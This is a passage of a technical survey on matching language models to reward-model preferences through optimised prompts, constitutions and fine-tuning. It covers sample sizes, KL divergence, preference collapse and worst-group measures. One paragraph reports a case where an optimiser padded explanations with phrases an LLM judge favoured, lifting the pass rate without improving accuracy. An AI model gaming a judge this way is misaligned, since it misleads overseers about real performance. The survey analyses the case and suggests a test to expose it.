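Text placed before the user's input can also convey a reward model's preferences, without changing the language model's weights. Such a prompt takes few resources to make, is easy to read, and works with models that only their owners can fine-tune. But it can only bring out behaviour that the model already produces under some wording. Most experiments on optimised prompts also measure task success rather than fidelity to a reward model.

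### From scores to instructions

The simplest method is to search for one instruction that raises the average score over many inputs. *PRL* (Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda, 2025) trains a model to propose instructions. A separate model with fixed weights answers training inputs under each instruction, and reinforcement learning favours the proposals with the highest average reward. The experiments use task measures such as accuracy as rewards, but a reward model's scores could replace them.

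Another method rewrites each input separately. In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed ChatGPT an input with a preferred and a rejected response, and asked it to rewrite the input to request whatever made the preferred response better. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 14,000 such rewrites. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to the rewritten inputs beat its responses to the originals 22 percentage points more often than they lost, a win rate of 61% when ties count as half.

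Developers can also extract written principles from a set of preferences and give those to the model.

### How much of the fine-tuning gain a prompter recovers

Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, analyse the method that rewrites inputs. They call the rewriting model a prompter and compare two policies: the exact RLHF solution, and the frozen model answering rewritten inputs. The gap between their mean scores splits into two parts:

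gap = (RLHF solution − frozen model) − (frozen model with prompter − frozen model)

The first bracket is what ideal fine-tuning would add, which doesn't depend on the prompter, and the second is what the prompter recovers. The gap can be negative because the RLHF solution gives up some score to stay near the reference model.

Training uses the RLHF objective with rewrites in place of responses, λ in place of β, and the original prompter as the reference. The optimal prompter therefore gives each rewrite a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(R/λ), where R is the mean score of the frozen model's responses to that rewrite.

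The table shows the result for the bread prompt at λ = 0.25, assuming the original prompter leaves the question unchanged half the time and otherwise adds a request for the most likely cause.

| Policy | A (likely cause) | B (list) | C (bakery) | Mean score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 10% | 60% | 30% | 1.44 | 0 |
| Frozen model with the added request | 50% | 45% | 5% | 2.10 | 0.59 |
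| Best prompter, λ = 0.25 | 47% | 46% | 7% | 2.06 | 0.51 |
| Best-of-4 | 34% | 65% | 1% | 2.12 | 0.45 |
| Exact RLHF solution, β = 0.25 | 45% | 55% | under 0.1% | 2.18 | 0.63 |

Fine-tuning would add 0.74, and the prompter recovers 0.62 of it. Best-of-4 scores higher than the prompter with less KL divergence because it rejects the bakery almost every time. The prompter can only choose between two wordings, both of which sometimes lead to the bakery.

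Trivedi and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the gap:

gap ≤ r_max × (distance from the frozen model to the RLHF solution) + r_max × (average change in responses caused by the original prompter's rewrites) − λ × (KL divergence between the trained and original prompters)

Here r_max is the highest possible score. Both distances are total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses. On the bread prompt, the bound is 0.85 + 0.48 − 0.11 = 1.21. The true gap is 0.12, and without a prompter it would be 0.74, so in this example the bound gives no reason to use a prompter.

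Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the prompter can match RLHF if its KL divergence is large enough to cancel the first two terms. Here the divergence would have to be 5.3, but with two equally likely rewrites it cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69. The prompter only reweights rewrites that it could already produce, so its success depends on whether a good one is among them.

The experiments used PPO to train two small prompters, Phi-3.5-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. An open reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, scored the responses. GPT-4 then compared responses with and without the prompter on 100 samples from each of three datasets. The win rates below count undecided comparisons as ties.

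| Prompter and frozen model | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | Orca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 with Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 54.5% | 68.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B with Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 72% | 66.5% |
| Phi-3.5 with Qwen-2.5-7B | 66% | 65.5% | 50% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B with Qwen-2.5-7B | 63% | 67% | 66% |

The average is 65%, and each figure has a standard error of up to 5 points. The prompters usually helped, but the prompted model was compared only with the unprompted one.

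The paper also compares the prompted models' mean reward with that of a model fine-tuned by RLHF, and the prompted models come close. This comparison is more relevant to fidelity because the same reward model scores both. However, the team used untuned default training settings, so their RLHF model may fall well short of the theory's exact solution. They also sampled at a temperature of 1.5 and excluded less likely words, so the scores do not describe either model's own distribution.

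### Principles that reproduce a set of choices

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat the problem as compression. Given a set of response pairs with the preferred one marked, they look for a short list of principles, called a constitution, that lets a language model reproduce the marks. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model sees one marked pair at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
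2. A clustering algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The algorithm keeps one random principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and votes for one response, or marks the principle as irrelevant.
5. The algorithm discards principles that do more harm than good or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few, usually five.

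A judge model then reads the constitution and chooses between the responses in each pair. The experiments measure agreement, the share of pairs on which the judge makes the original choice. The table compares this judge with one that picks the better response without a constitution. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the synthetic data and GPT-4o judged the rest.

| Dataset | Pairs | Agreement without constitution | Agreement with constitution |
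|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, unrelated to the judge's own preferences | 30 | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Synthetic, matching them | 30 | 100% | 92.2% |
| Synthetic, opposing them | 30 | 0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval, human choices | 65 | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, choices reversed | 65 | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, user A | 12 | 83.3% | 93.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, user B | 9 | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| PRISM, group A | 30 | 58.3% | 77.2% |
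| PRISM, group B | 80 | 57.1% | 61.5% |

Only the AlpacaEval tests used new pairs. The other tests reused the pairs from which the constitutions were generated, so their results measure how well the principles summarise the data, not whether they generalise.

The comparison with the unprompted judge matters more than the raw agreement rate. On the ordinary AlpacaEval data, the judge reached 68.5% agreement with a constitution but did slightly better without one, because it already shared most of the annotators' preferences. The reversed choices are a better test of whether the constitution conveys the preferences, and there it raised agreement by almost 40 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 39.5% with the same constitutions, so whether a constitution works depends on the model prompted with it.

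The PRISM test, which used choices by people from two regions, also included the control suggested earlier for reward models, a copy of someone else's preferences. Agreement with group A's choices was 77.2% with group A's own constitution and 50% with group B's.

None of these tests compared results with a reward model's choices, although the algorithm would run unchanged on pairs labelled by a reward model. Even then, it would reproduce only which response the reward model preferred, not how strongly. Findeis and colleagues also stress that different constitutions can fit the same data equally well, so a good fit does not show that the principles are the reasons for the choices.

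### Judging well and writing well

A constitution that helps a model judge responses may not help it write them. Judging only requires recognising the better of two finished responses, and the route-finding model in the previous section showed that this ability does not guarantee that a model can produce a good response itself.

A principle can also have a different effect when it is used as a writing instruction. One principle that Findeis and colleagues tested favours the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to 97% of the PRISM pairs and picked the preferred response in 58% of those, so it is a weak but useful clue for a judge choosing between two responses of ordinary length. A writer given the same principle might make every answer too long, sometimes longer than any in the data.

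To test judging, a tester collects new response pairs, has the reward model score them, and asks the language model to choose a response from each pair, both with and without the constitution in its prompt. Showing each pair in both orders reduces the effect of position. The tester then measures how much the constitution increases the language model's agreement with the reward model.

To test whether a constitution can guide writing, the tester puts it in the system prompt (the instruction placed before every input), rephrasing the principles as directions where necessary, and generates new responses. The tester then uses the reward model to compare these with responses from the unprompted model and with best-of-N responses at several values of N. A constitution could pass the judging test but fail this one, in which case it would be useful for replacing the reward model as a scorer but not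 for steering the responses users see.

### How many inputs a comparison needs

Differences between prompts are often small compared with the randomness of the responses. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, measured both. They generated 16 system prompts and sampled 128 responses to each question under each prompt, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Each response scored 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. They then split the variation in the prompts' average scores into two parts:

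expected variance = sampling noise + variance of the prompts' true averages

With K questions and M responses to each, the noise is proportional to 1/(K × M). The true differences were larger than the noise on training questions for IFBench, which checks whether responses obey precise instructions, but smaller than the noise on AIME, a mathematics competition. The true differences also shrank as the team averaged over more questions, because a prompt that helped on one question often hurt on another.

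This made AIME a poor training set for prompt search. Training on all 30 questions from 2024 left accuracy on the 2025 questions at about 47%, while training on just two, chosen because they separated the prompts well, raised it to 54%. Filtering hurt on IFBench. Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.5% after training on all 64 inputs, but only to 35.4% after training on one, even though the single input produced the largest rise in training reward.

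Filtering can therefore help find a prompt, but a fidelity test needs a representative sample of inputs, even if the difference it shows is small. Inputs chosen because they distinguish between prompts exaggerate the average difference users would see.

The same reasoning gives the sample size for comparing two prompts on the same inputs. Let s be the standard deviation of scores among responses to one input, and τ the standard deviation across inputs of the true difference between the prompts. Then

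standard error of the average difference = √((2s²/M + τ²)/K)

Suppose s is 1 and one prompt is truly better by 0.1 on average. The table shows how many inputs are needed for that difference to be twice its standard error.

| Responses per input under each prompt | Inputs if the difference varies little (τ = 0.3) | Inputs if it varies a lot (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 836 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 236 | 600 |
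| 16 | 86 | 450 |

Sampling more responses per input helps a great deal when the better prompt is better on almost every input, but if its advantage depends on the input, only adding inputs helps.

Many published tests are much smaller than this. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent read a file of past attempts and wrote an improved prompt in one pass, for about $1.60. The test sets had 40 to 50 items, which gives a standard error of about 7 points per run. On retail customer-service tasks, three prompt-optimisation methods averaged 40.0%, 39.2% and 38.3% over three runs, which are too close together to rank the methods.

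### KL divergence and ranking agreement for a prompt

To estimate a prompt's KL divergence, a tester samples responses with the instruction in the prompt, computes each response's log probability with and without the instruction, and applies the estimators from the theory section.

A prompter needs one more step, because several rewrites could lead to the same response. The response's exact probability is an average over all possible rewrites, which is usually impractical to compute. Using only the rewrite that produced each response gives an estimate of the KL divergence that is, on average, never below the true value. For the best prompter on the bread prompt, the estimate averages 0.55 and the true value is 0.51.

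To measure ranking agreement, the tester applies the same calculation to a fixed set of responses. A response's log probability with the instruction minus its log probability without it is the prompt's implicit reward, up to a constant. As with a fine-tuned copy, the tester checks how often this implicit reward ranks pairs of responses in the same order as the reward model. Asking the model which response is better is a different test and may give different results. Many hosted models do not provide log probabilities for supplied text, so testers have to rely on win rates and judging tests for those models.

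The length of a prompt edit cannot replace KL divergence as a measure of changed behaviour, because one line can change behaviour greatly and a long addition may change almost nothing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares changes to weights, selection among samples and changes to prompts. It distinguishes limits on the text, such as a maximum number of edits, from limits on behaviour, such as a maximum KL divergence.

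For example, suppose a model answers in French once in a million times, and the instruction "Answer in French" makes it do so every time. That instruction causes a KL divergence of at least log 1,000,000, or 13.8. By the standard formula, best-of-N would need about 2.7 million draws to reach 13.8. If the reward model's scores don't depend on language, the change doesn't increase the reward. By contrast, Batorski and colleagues found two nearly identical summarisation prompts that gave markedly different results.

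A readable prompt can also make a score misleading. Wahi's comparison cites a case from the author's own work on automated document review, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes it more fully. A language model judged whether a system's explanations matched those of human reviewers. An optimiser rewrote the system's prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of terms the judge favoured. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

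This is a single case, the judge was a language model rather than a reward model, and the test sets were small. The sets used to score explanations seem to have had fewer than 20 cases each. No single sample size below 20 gives both percentages, so the two rates may come from different samples. The rise is still too large to be due to chance alone. In one sense the prompt copied the judge's preferences faithfully, since it produced what the judge rewarded. A tester could expose the trick by deleting the opening passage from each explanation and scoring the rest again.

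### Few direct comparisons with fine-tuning and best-of-N

The most informative experiment would use one language model and one reward model to compare an optimised prompt, a fine-tuned copy of the language model and best-of-N on the same new inputs. Few studies approximate this design, and none of those described here includes all three methods with real language models.

| Work | Prompt | Fine-tuned model | Best-of-N | One reward model for all |
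|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivedi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for mean reward |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mahmud and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wahi's comparison | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Yes |

Cheng and colleagues report that rewriting inputs beat both PPO and DPO, but the judges were language models rather than a shared reward model.

Wahi's simulation has only five possible outputs, and its stand-in for a prompt can shift probability in just one fixed direction and by a limited amount. With the first of two invented reward models, the prompt stand-in's score rises from 0.30 to at most 0.79, at a KL divergence of 1.22, and best-of-9 reaches the same score at 1.21. Drawing more samples takes best-of-N close to the maximum score of 1, and the stand-in for fine-tuning reaches 0.92 at its strongest setting. This reward model overrates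 some bad outputs, so the prompt stand-in ends with the highest true quality of the three even though it reproduces the reward model's preferences least faithfully. With the second reward model, which overrates a common output, the prompt stand-in's true quality falls almost to zero. Wahi does not claim that real prompts behave like this stand-in, so the simulation only shows that these outcomes are possible.

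Prompts and best-of-N also interact. Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models*, compared two prompts on 1,000 requests, using best-of-N with up to 24 samples. The best prompt and the best N depended on how the score weighted helpfulness and harmlessness.

The spread of scores matters as well as their average. Suppose one prompt gives normally distributed scores with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another gives a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The first is better for single responses, but the second is better for best-of-4, which raises the means to about 1.51 and 1.62 respectively. Trivedi and colleagues' prompted models had less varied rewards than either the unprompted or the fine-tuned ones. If that reflects less variation among responses to the same input, the prompted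 models would gain less from best-of-N. A comparison should therefore test each prompt with the number of samples the finished system will use.

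## Breakdowns by type of input, and what averages hide

Most comparisons of copies average the results over test prompts. Suppose the reward model scores one copy 0.90 higher than the reference model on every prompt. It scores another copy 1.0 higher on 98% of prompts and 4.0 lower on the remaining 2%. The second copy's average gain is also 0.90 (0.98 × 1.0 − 0.02 × 4.0).

KL divergence and win rate can miss the difference too. Suppose the reference model's scores on each prompt are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on common prompts and 4 on rare ones, and each copy shifts the distribution without changing its shape. A shift of g standard deviations requires a KL divergence of g²/2 and gives a win rate over the reference model of Φ(g/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

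| Copy | Average gain | Average KL divergence | Win rate over the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even copy: gains 0.90 everywhere | 0.90 | 0.40 | 73% |
| Uneven copy: gains 1.0 on 98%, loses 4.0 on 2% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 75% |

The uneven copy has the higher win rate. Its KL divergence is 0.50 on both common and rare prompts, because KL divergence measures how far a copy has moved but not in which direction.

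### Why rare inputs fall behind

Such gaps tend to appear on the same kinds of input because of how training works. Training maximises an average, and rare prompts add little to it. Raising the uneven copy's gain on rare prompts from −4.0 to 1.0 would add 0.10 to its average gain, and so would raising its gain on common prompts from 1.0 to 1.1. Common prompts also supply nearly all the training examples. If each training step uses 64 random prompts, 27% of steps include no rare prompt.

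*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) changes the DPO objective to counter this:

loss = (1 − χ) × (weighted average of the groups' losses) + χ × (loss of the worst group)

With χ = 0 this is ordinary training, and with χ = 1 only the worst group counts. The paper recommends a mixture because training for the worst group alone often worsens average performance. Developers can use this objective only if they have already identified the groups.

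The training responses may also lack the kind of response the reward model prefers. Suppose the reference model writes that kind of response to a rare type of prompt once in 1,000 attempts. If the training data include 20 such prompts with eight responses each, there is an 85% chance that none of the 160 responses is of the preferred kind, in which case the copy can learn only which of the other responses the reward model scores highest.

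*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for DPO, assuming Bradley-Terry preferences and a simple class of policies. It uses "coverage" in a different sense, to mean how well the sampled responses represent those the ideal policy would write. If all the responses come from the reference model, then in the worst case the copy's KL divergence from the ideal policy shrinks no faster than C/n, where n is the number of labelled pairs and C is larger when coverage is poorer. C can grow exponentially with the distance between the reference model and the ideal policy.

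Sampling fresh responses from the latest copy in each round is much faster, because a better copy produces more informative responses, and the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But this guarantee holds only if each batch exceeds a size that depends on C, so fresh sampling may not help on prompts where no batch is large enough to include a preferred response.

Learning is also slow where the reward model gives the policy's responses almost the same score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, the variance of the scores of a policy's responses to one prompt. Their work builds on an earlier proof that the training signal from a prompt shrinks as this variance falls. In the simplest case, each response has its own adjustable parameter, and the initial push on response y is

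π(y) × (r(y) − mean score)

On the bread prompt, the push on A is 0.10 × (2.4 − 1.44), or 0.096. On a rare prompt, the reference model might write a response that scores 2.4 once in 1,000 times and responses that score 2.0 otherwise. The push on the better response would then be 0.0004, which is 1/240 as large. The reward variance is 0.90 on the bread prompt and 0.00016 on the rare one.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the average variance a thousandfold raises this lower bound tenfold. Because the average is over all training prompts, the theorem does not predict which prompts will lag. The better reason to expect gaps on particular kinds of input is that some prompts give a weaker signal.

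They trained Pythia 2.8B against seven reward models, using ArmoRM's scores as a proxy for true human preferences. They made one of the seven by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores while keeping its ranking. It was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.11, and the policy's true reward rose more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. Five of the others ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly, but their variances were between 0.31 and 0.63. Across the six reward models other than ArmoRM, the correlation between variance and the gain in training reward after one pass through the data was 0.98.

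Best-of-N uses only the ranking of responses, so shrinking the gaps between their scores has no effect on it. On prompts where scores vary little, best-of-N therefore keeps its full advantage over the reference model, while a copy trained on scores lags behind. Training on quantiles should reduce this problem, because quantiles are evenly spread however small the score gaps are.

### Why raw scores from different prompts cannot be pooled

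The test prompts where a copy's responses score lowest are not necessarily its weak points, because the scores on each prompt include an arbitrary constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) traces this constant to pairwise training, which supervises only the differences between scores.

Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, give the example of a very good response to one request that scores 1 and a mediocre response to another that scores 100. They add that the size of a score gap may not be comparable between requests either. Under the Bradley-Terry model it would be, since a gap of 0.4 means a 60/40 preference on every prompt, but their claim is plausible in practice, especially for kinds of prompt with few training comparisons.

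Two invented prompts show how sorting by raw score can go wrong.

| Prompt | Reference model's mean score | Copy's mean score | Best-of-16's mean score | Copy's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal question | −2.8 | −1.0 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cooking question | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The copy nearly matches best-of-16 on the legal question and does worse than the reference model on the cooking question, yet its raw score is lower on the legal question. Subtracting the copy's score from best-of-16's score on the same prompt removes the arbitrary constant and correctly shows a larger gap on the cooking question. If the size of the gaps is also in doubt, win rates and quantiles are safer because they depend only on the ranking.

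The problem arises because developers usually compare responses to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory also allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. Training on enough of these would make reward levels comparable across prompts.

### Evidence from image classifiers and language models

The clearest early evidence comes from image classification. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) compared student networks trained by distillation with students of the same design trained on ordinary labels. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, distilling one ResNet-34 network into another raised average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points. Accuracy on the ten worst classes also fell in the other five combinations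 of teacher and student, by 0.4 to 3.8 points.

Distillation can also help the worst class, as it did on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On a version of CIFAR-100 with some classes made rare, it raised average accuracy by 2.2 points but lowered worst-class accuracy by 1.5. Worst-class accuracy did not fall when CIFAR-10 was changed in the same way, so rarity alone does not predict which classes distillation will harm. On the rare-class version of CIFAR-100, the teacher was often confident and wrong on the weak classes, and the student copied those errors and made more of its own.

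These figures measure the students' accuracy, not their fidelity. *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024) compared students directly with their teachers. Their accuracy differed significantly on 10% to 41% of classes, depending on the dataset and training settings. Some of these differences may be improvements, but they still make the student less faithful to the teacher.

Kutalev and Markoff compared tuned language models with the original on ten types of task, including summarisation, translation and open questions. They used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model against their own reward model. The trained model's average reward rose well above the original's, but in side-by-side comparisons it was better on some types of task and worse on others.

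The reward model itself may be the cause. On responses written by the original model, the reward model agreed with human assessors on 72% of summarisation pairs when they preferred the longer summary, but on only 34% when they preferred the shorter one. Translation showed a similar split. A model that faithfully reproduced these preferences would get worse at some tasks. The paper reports only the overall average reward. Reporting it separately for each type of task would show whether the model had failed to reproduce the reward model's preferences or had reproduced its errors.

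The same team also trained three models with DPO, and their results show how little an overall win rate can reveal.

| Training data for DPO | Examples | Wins against the original | Types of task that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses from various other models | About 200,000 | 57 to 43 | Several |
| Responses the original model found about as predictable as its own | About 380,000 | 64 to 36 | 2 of 10, slightly |
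| The original model's own responses | About 11,000 | 64 to 36 | None |

The last two models have the same overall result, but only one improved without getting worse on any type of input. That model learned from its own responses, which fits the explanation that gaps appear where the training responses differ from what the model writes. However, the datasets also differed in size and labelling, which could also explain the result.

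Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* that distilled language models can lose truthfulness and ethical behaviour because the training text contains few examples of either. Their tables have no scores for the teachers, so they don't measure how much was lost, but they do show that an average can hide such changes. Repairing a distilled 760-million-parameter GPT-2 improved its ethics measure by 8.6%, while its perplexity, an average measure of how well it predicts text, changed by only 1.3%, so a loss of the same size could also go unnoticed.

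### Preference collapse

Averages can also hide a loss within a single prompt. When a reward model prefers one answer to another by 70/30, a copy may almost stop writing the less preferred answer. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this loss "preference collapse", and it follows from the odds formula in the first section.

When two responses to the same prompt are compared, a response's reward share is the probability that it is preferred under the reward model's scores, and its reference share is how often the reference model produces it rather than the other. With β = 1, if a response has a reward share of 30% and a reference share of 1%, the odds that the copy produces it rather than the other are 3/7 × 1/99, a share of 0.4%.

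Such lopsided reference shares are common. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt, the reference shares were usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward shares were spread much more evenly. They suspect that differences in response length are part of the cause. But these shares compare two specific responses, and many responses can express the same view. A copy could drop one wording of a minority view and keep others, so a test for collapse should group responses by the view they express.

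A small β produces collapse even when the reference model gives both answers equal probability. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculate that at β = 0.1, when preferences split 80/20, the minority answer makes up only 0.0001% of responses. They report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1.

Xiao and colleagues' correction replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety. Used alone, this reward made OPT-1.3B write unnatural text, with a perplexity of 2,344 against about 7 for ordinary RLHF. This is probably because most possible strings of tokens are meaningless, but the reward model's scores still give them some probability. The final version therefore rewards variety only among responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model and keeps the KL penalty for the rest.

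This version lowered the preference matching divergence for Llama-2-7B from 2.23 to 1.57, its largest improvement on this model. At β = 0.1, the best result was a fall from 1.53 to 1.33. A copy that always writes one particular response from each pair has a divergence of log(1/p), where p is that response's reward share. A divergence of 2.23 therefore corresponds to always writing a response with a reward share of 11%, and 1.57 to one with a share of 21%. The corrected model was still far from matching the reward model's preferences.

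The correction also lengthened Llama's average response from 108 to 254 tokens and raised its perplexity from 4.82 to 5.64. Entropy, a measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the new term is supposed to increase variety. Since length affects the probabilities that the divergence compares, some of the improvement may come from the longer responses.

Many products should give the majority answer. Slocum and colleagues point out that favouring the majority filters out errors when annotators disagree because some of them make mistakes. If annotators choose the correct answer over a wrong one 70% of the time, a copy that matches their preferences gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. An RLHF solution with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability gives the wrong answer about 0.02% of the time. Xiao and colleagues likewise require matching only on prompts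 that have no single correct answer.

Even on problems with a correct answer, collapse can reduce the chance that a user who draws several responses gets a correct one. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem where preferences between two methods are 60/40 and only the less popular method works. A copy that matches these preferences has an 87% chance of using the working method at least once in four attempts. At β = 0.1, the chance is about 7%. In their experiments, a method with separate controls for variety and for closeness to the reference model worked best at settings between ordinary RLHF and full matching.

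Other remedies listed in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) change the reward model, such as by training a separate one for each group of annotators. That may represent people better, but it also changes the standard the tester uses to judge the copy.

Mean reward cannot reveal collapse, because it rises when the copy gives the top-scoring answer more often. On questions of taste or opinion, the tester can instead sample many responses from the copy, group them by the view they express, and compare each view's share with the share the reward model implies.

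### Measures of coverage

Coverage measures begin by dividing the test prompts into strata, such as languages or types of task. Let w_g be the share of real use that falls in stratum g. Ranking agreement in that stratum is

A_g = average, over the prompts in g, of (pairs in the reward model's order / pairs compared)

Overall agreement is the sum of w_g × A_g over all strata, where w_g is stratum g's share of the prompts and A_g is the agreement within that stratum. A small stratum, such as the drug-dose prompts in the first section, barely affects this sum, so a tester should report every A_g.

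The worst-group win rate against best-of-N is

W_min = the lowest value of W_g(N) over all strata

where W_g(N) is the win rate against best-of-N on the prompts in g. A perfect copy has an expected win rate of 50% in every stratum, so the target is the same for easy and hard inputs. A less erratic alternative is to average the k lowest strata, as Lukasik and colleagues do for the error rates of classifiers.

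Another measure needs no strata:

B = share of prompts on which the copy's mean score is below the reference model's

This counts the inputs that copying made worse. It requires many responses per prompt, as the even and uneven copies from the start of this section show. Their true values of B are 0% and 2%.

| Responses per prompt from each model | Measured B, even copy | Measured B, uneven copy |
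|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 25% |
| 16 | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 64 | 0.2% | 2.0% |

With one response per prompt, chance produces nearly all the apparent failures, and the even copy looks slightly worse than the uneven one.

B treats a small loss and a disaster alike. The shortfall distribution keeps the size of each loss:

s(x) = (best-of-N's mean score on prompt x) − (copy's mean score on x)

S(t) = share of prompts with s(x) above t

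Compared with best-of-4, the even copy falls short by about 0.13 on common prompts and 3.2 on rare ones, while the uneven copy falls short by 0.03 and 8.1. Both have an average shortfall of 0.19, but S(5) is 0% for the even copy and 2% for the uneven one. The even copy also has a gap on rare prompts because a gain of 0.90 is small where scores vary widely. A tester can summarise the upper end of the distribution of shortfalls by its CVaR, the average shortfall over a stated worst fraction of prompts.

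For the prompts with the largest measured shortfalls, the measurements exaggerate how bad the shortfalls are, because some of these prompts rank among the worst due to unlucky samples. To avoid this, the tester can use half the responses to each prompt to find the worst prompts and the other half to measure their shortfalls.

### Choosing strata

Type of task, language and topic are natural ways to group inputs because developers can act on what they find. Kutalev and Markoff also gave each of their ten types of task its own criteria for a good response, since a good chat reply and a good summary have little in common.

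A tester can also group prompts by possible causes of gaps, such as how many similar prompts the training data contained, how much their rewards vary, or how much better best-of-64 scores than best-of-4. A large improvement from best-of-4 to best-of-64 means that the reference model seldom writes what the reward model prefers. These measures depend only on the training data, the reference model and the reward model, so the tester can choose the groups before seeing the copy's results. Anyone who tries many groupings afterwards will eventually find one in which the copy looks bad by chance.

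A random sample of 1,000 prompts contains only about 20 from a stratum that makes up 2% of use. Testing similar numbers of prompts from each stratum is better, and weighting the results by w_g recovers the overall average.

Breakdowns also show where an average difference comes from, because each group of prompts contributes its own average difference multiplied by its share of the prompts. *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks down an average reward difference of 0.168 between paired responses this way.

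| Type of task | Share of prompts | Difference in reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured outputs | 43.4% | 0.259 | 0.112 |
| Workplace assistant | 19.3% | 0.248 | 0.048 |
| Multiple choice | 7.5% | 0.103 | 0.008 |
| Mathematics | 29.8% | 0.001 | under 0.001 |

Two types of task accounted for 95% of the difference, while mathematics accounted for almost none, despite making up almost a third of the prompts. These contributions depend on the reward scale of each type of task and on which responses the analysis included. Removing the minimum length for responses reduced the average difference to 0.066 and made the mathematics difference negative.

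### What small strata do to error bars

Dividing a fixed number of prompts into more strata makes each result less precise. In a stratum with n prompts and one comparison on each, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 0.5/√n. The lowest of several noisy results is also usually below its true value, so reporting the lowest stratum tends to understate its win rate. The table shows what a perfect copy of best-of-N would score on 1,000 test prompts.

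| Strata | Prompts in each | Standard error in each | Expected lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 50% |
| 5 | 200 | 3.5 points | 46% |
| 10 | 100 | 5.0 points | 42% |
| 20 | 50 | 7.1 points | 37% |

A worst-group win rate of 42% over ten strata is therefore no evidence of a gap.

In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) measured these effects for optimised prompts. They used Gemma 3 12B for three classification tasks and compared each prompt's accuracy on its worst group with that of the starting prompt. They judged accuracy against human labels rather than a reward model, but the statistics are the same. On toxic comment detection, the best of 36 prompts improved worst-group accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. By chance alone, the best of 36 would improve it by 2.7 points on average.

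To find the chance figure, they resampled the test examples 4,000 times. In each resample they subtracted every prompt's observed gain, so that no prompt was truly better than the starting one, and recorded the largest gain that remained. A tester can adapt this to a copy by resampling the prompts within each stratum, shifting every stratum's win rate so that it averages 50% across resamples, and recording the lowest win rate in each resample. The lowest observed win rate is evidence of a gap only if it is below nearly all of the recorded ones.

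The number of groups alone can determine whether an improvement is significant. On a language-inference task, 17 of 22 optimised prompts improved results significantly across the whole test set. When Marchenko and Somov split the same examples into ten random groups and looked at the worst group, none of the prompts showed a significant improvement. The average effect was unchanged, but the margins of error grew roughly with the square root of the number of groups.

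The minimum can also hide real progress. In a test of toxicity detection in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, by a significant 6.1 points. German slipped slightly, within the margin of error, and became the new worst language, so the minimum rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. Reporting the change in the initially worst stratum next to the change in the minimum makes such progress visible.

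Four of the optimised prompts significantly improved the group that started out worst. Marchenko and Somov ran these four unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, and none of the gains held on either model. Two of the prompts caused significant losses. An instruction that improves a weak group on one model therefore needs retesting on every other model that will use it.

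## Estimates of failures too rare to appear in a test set

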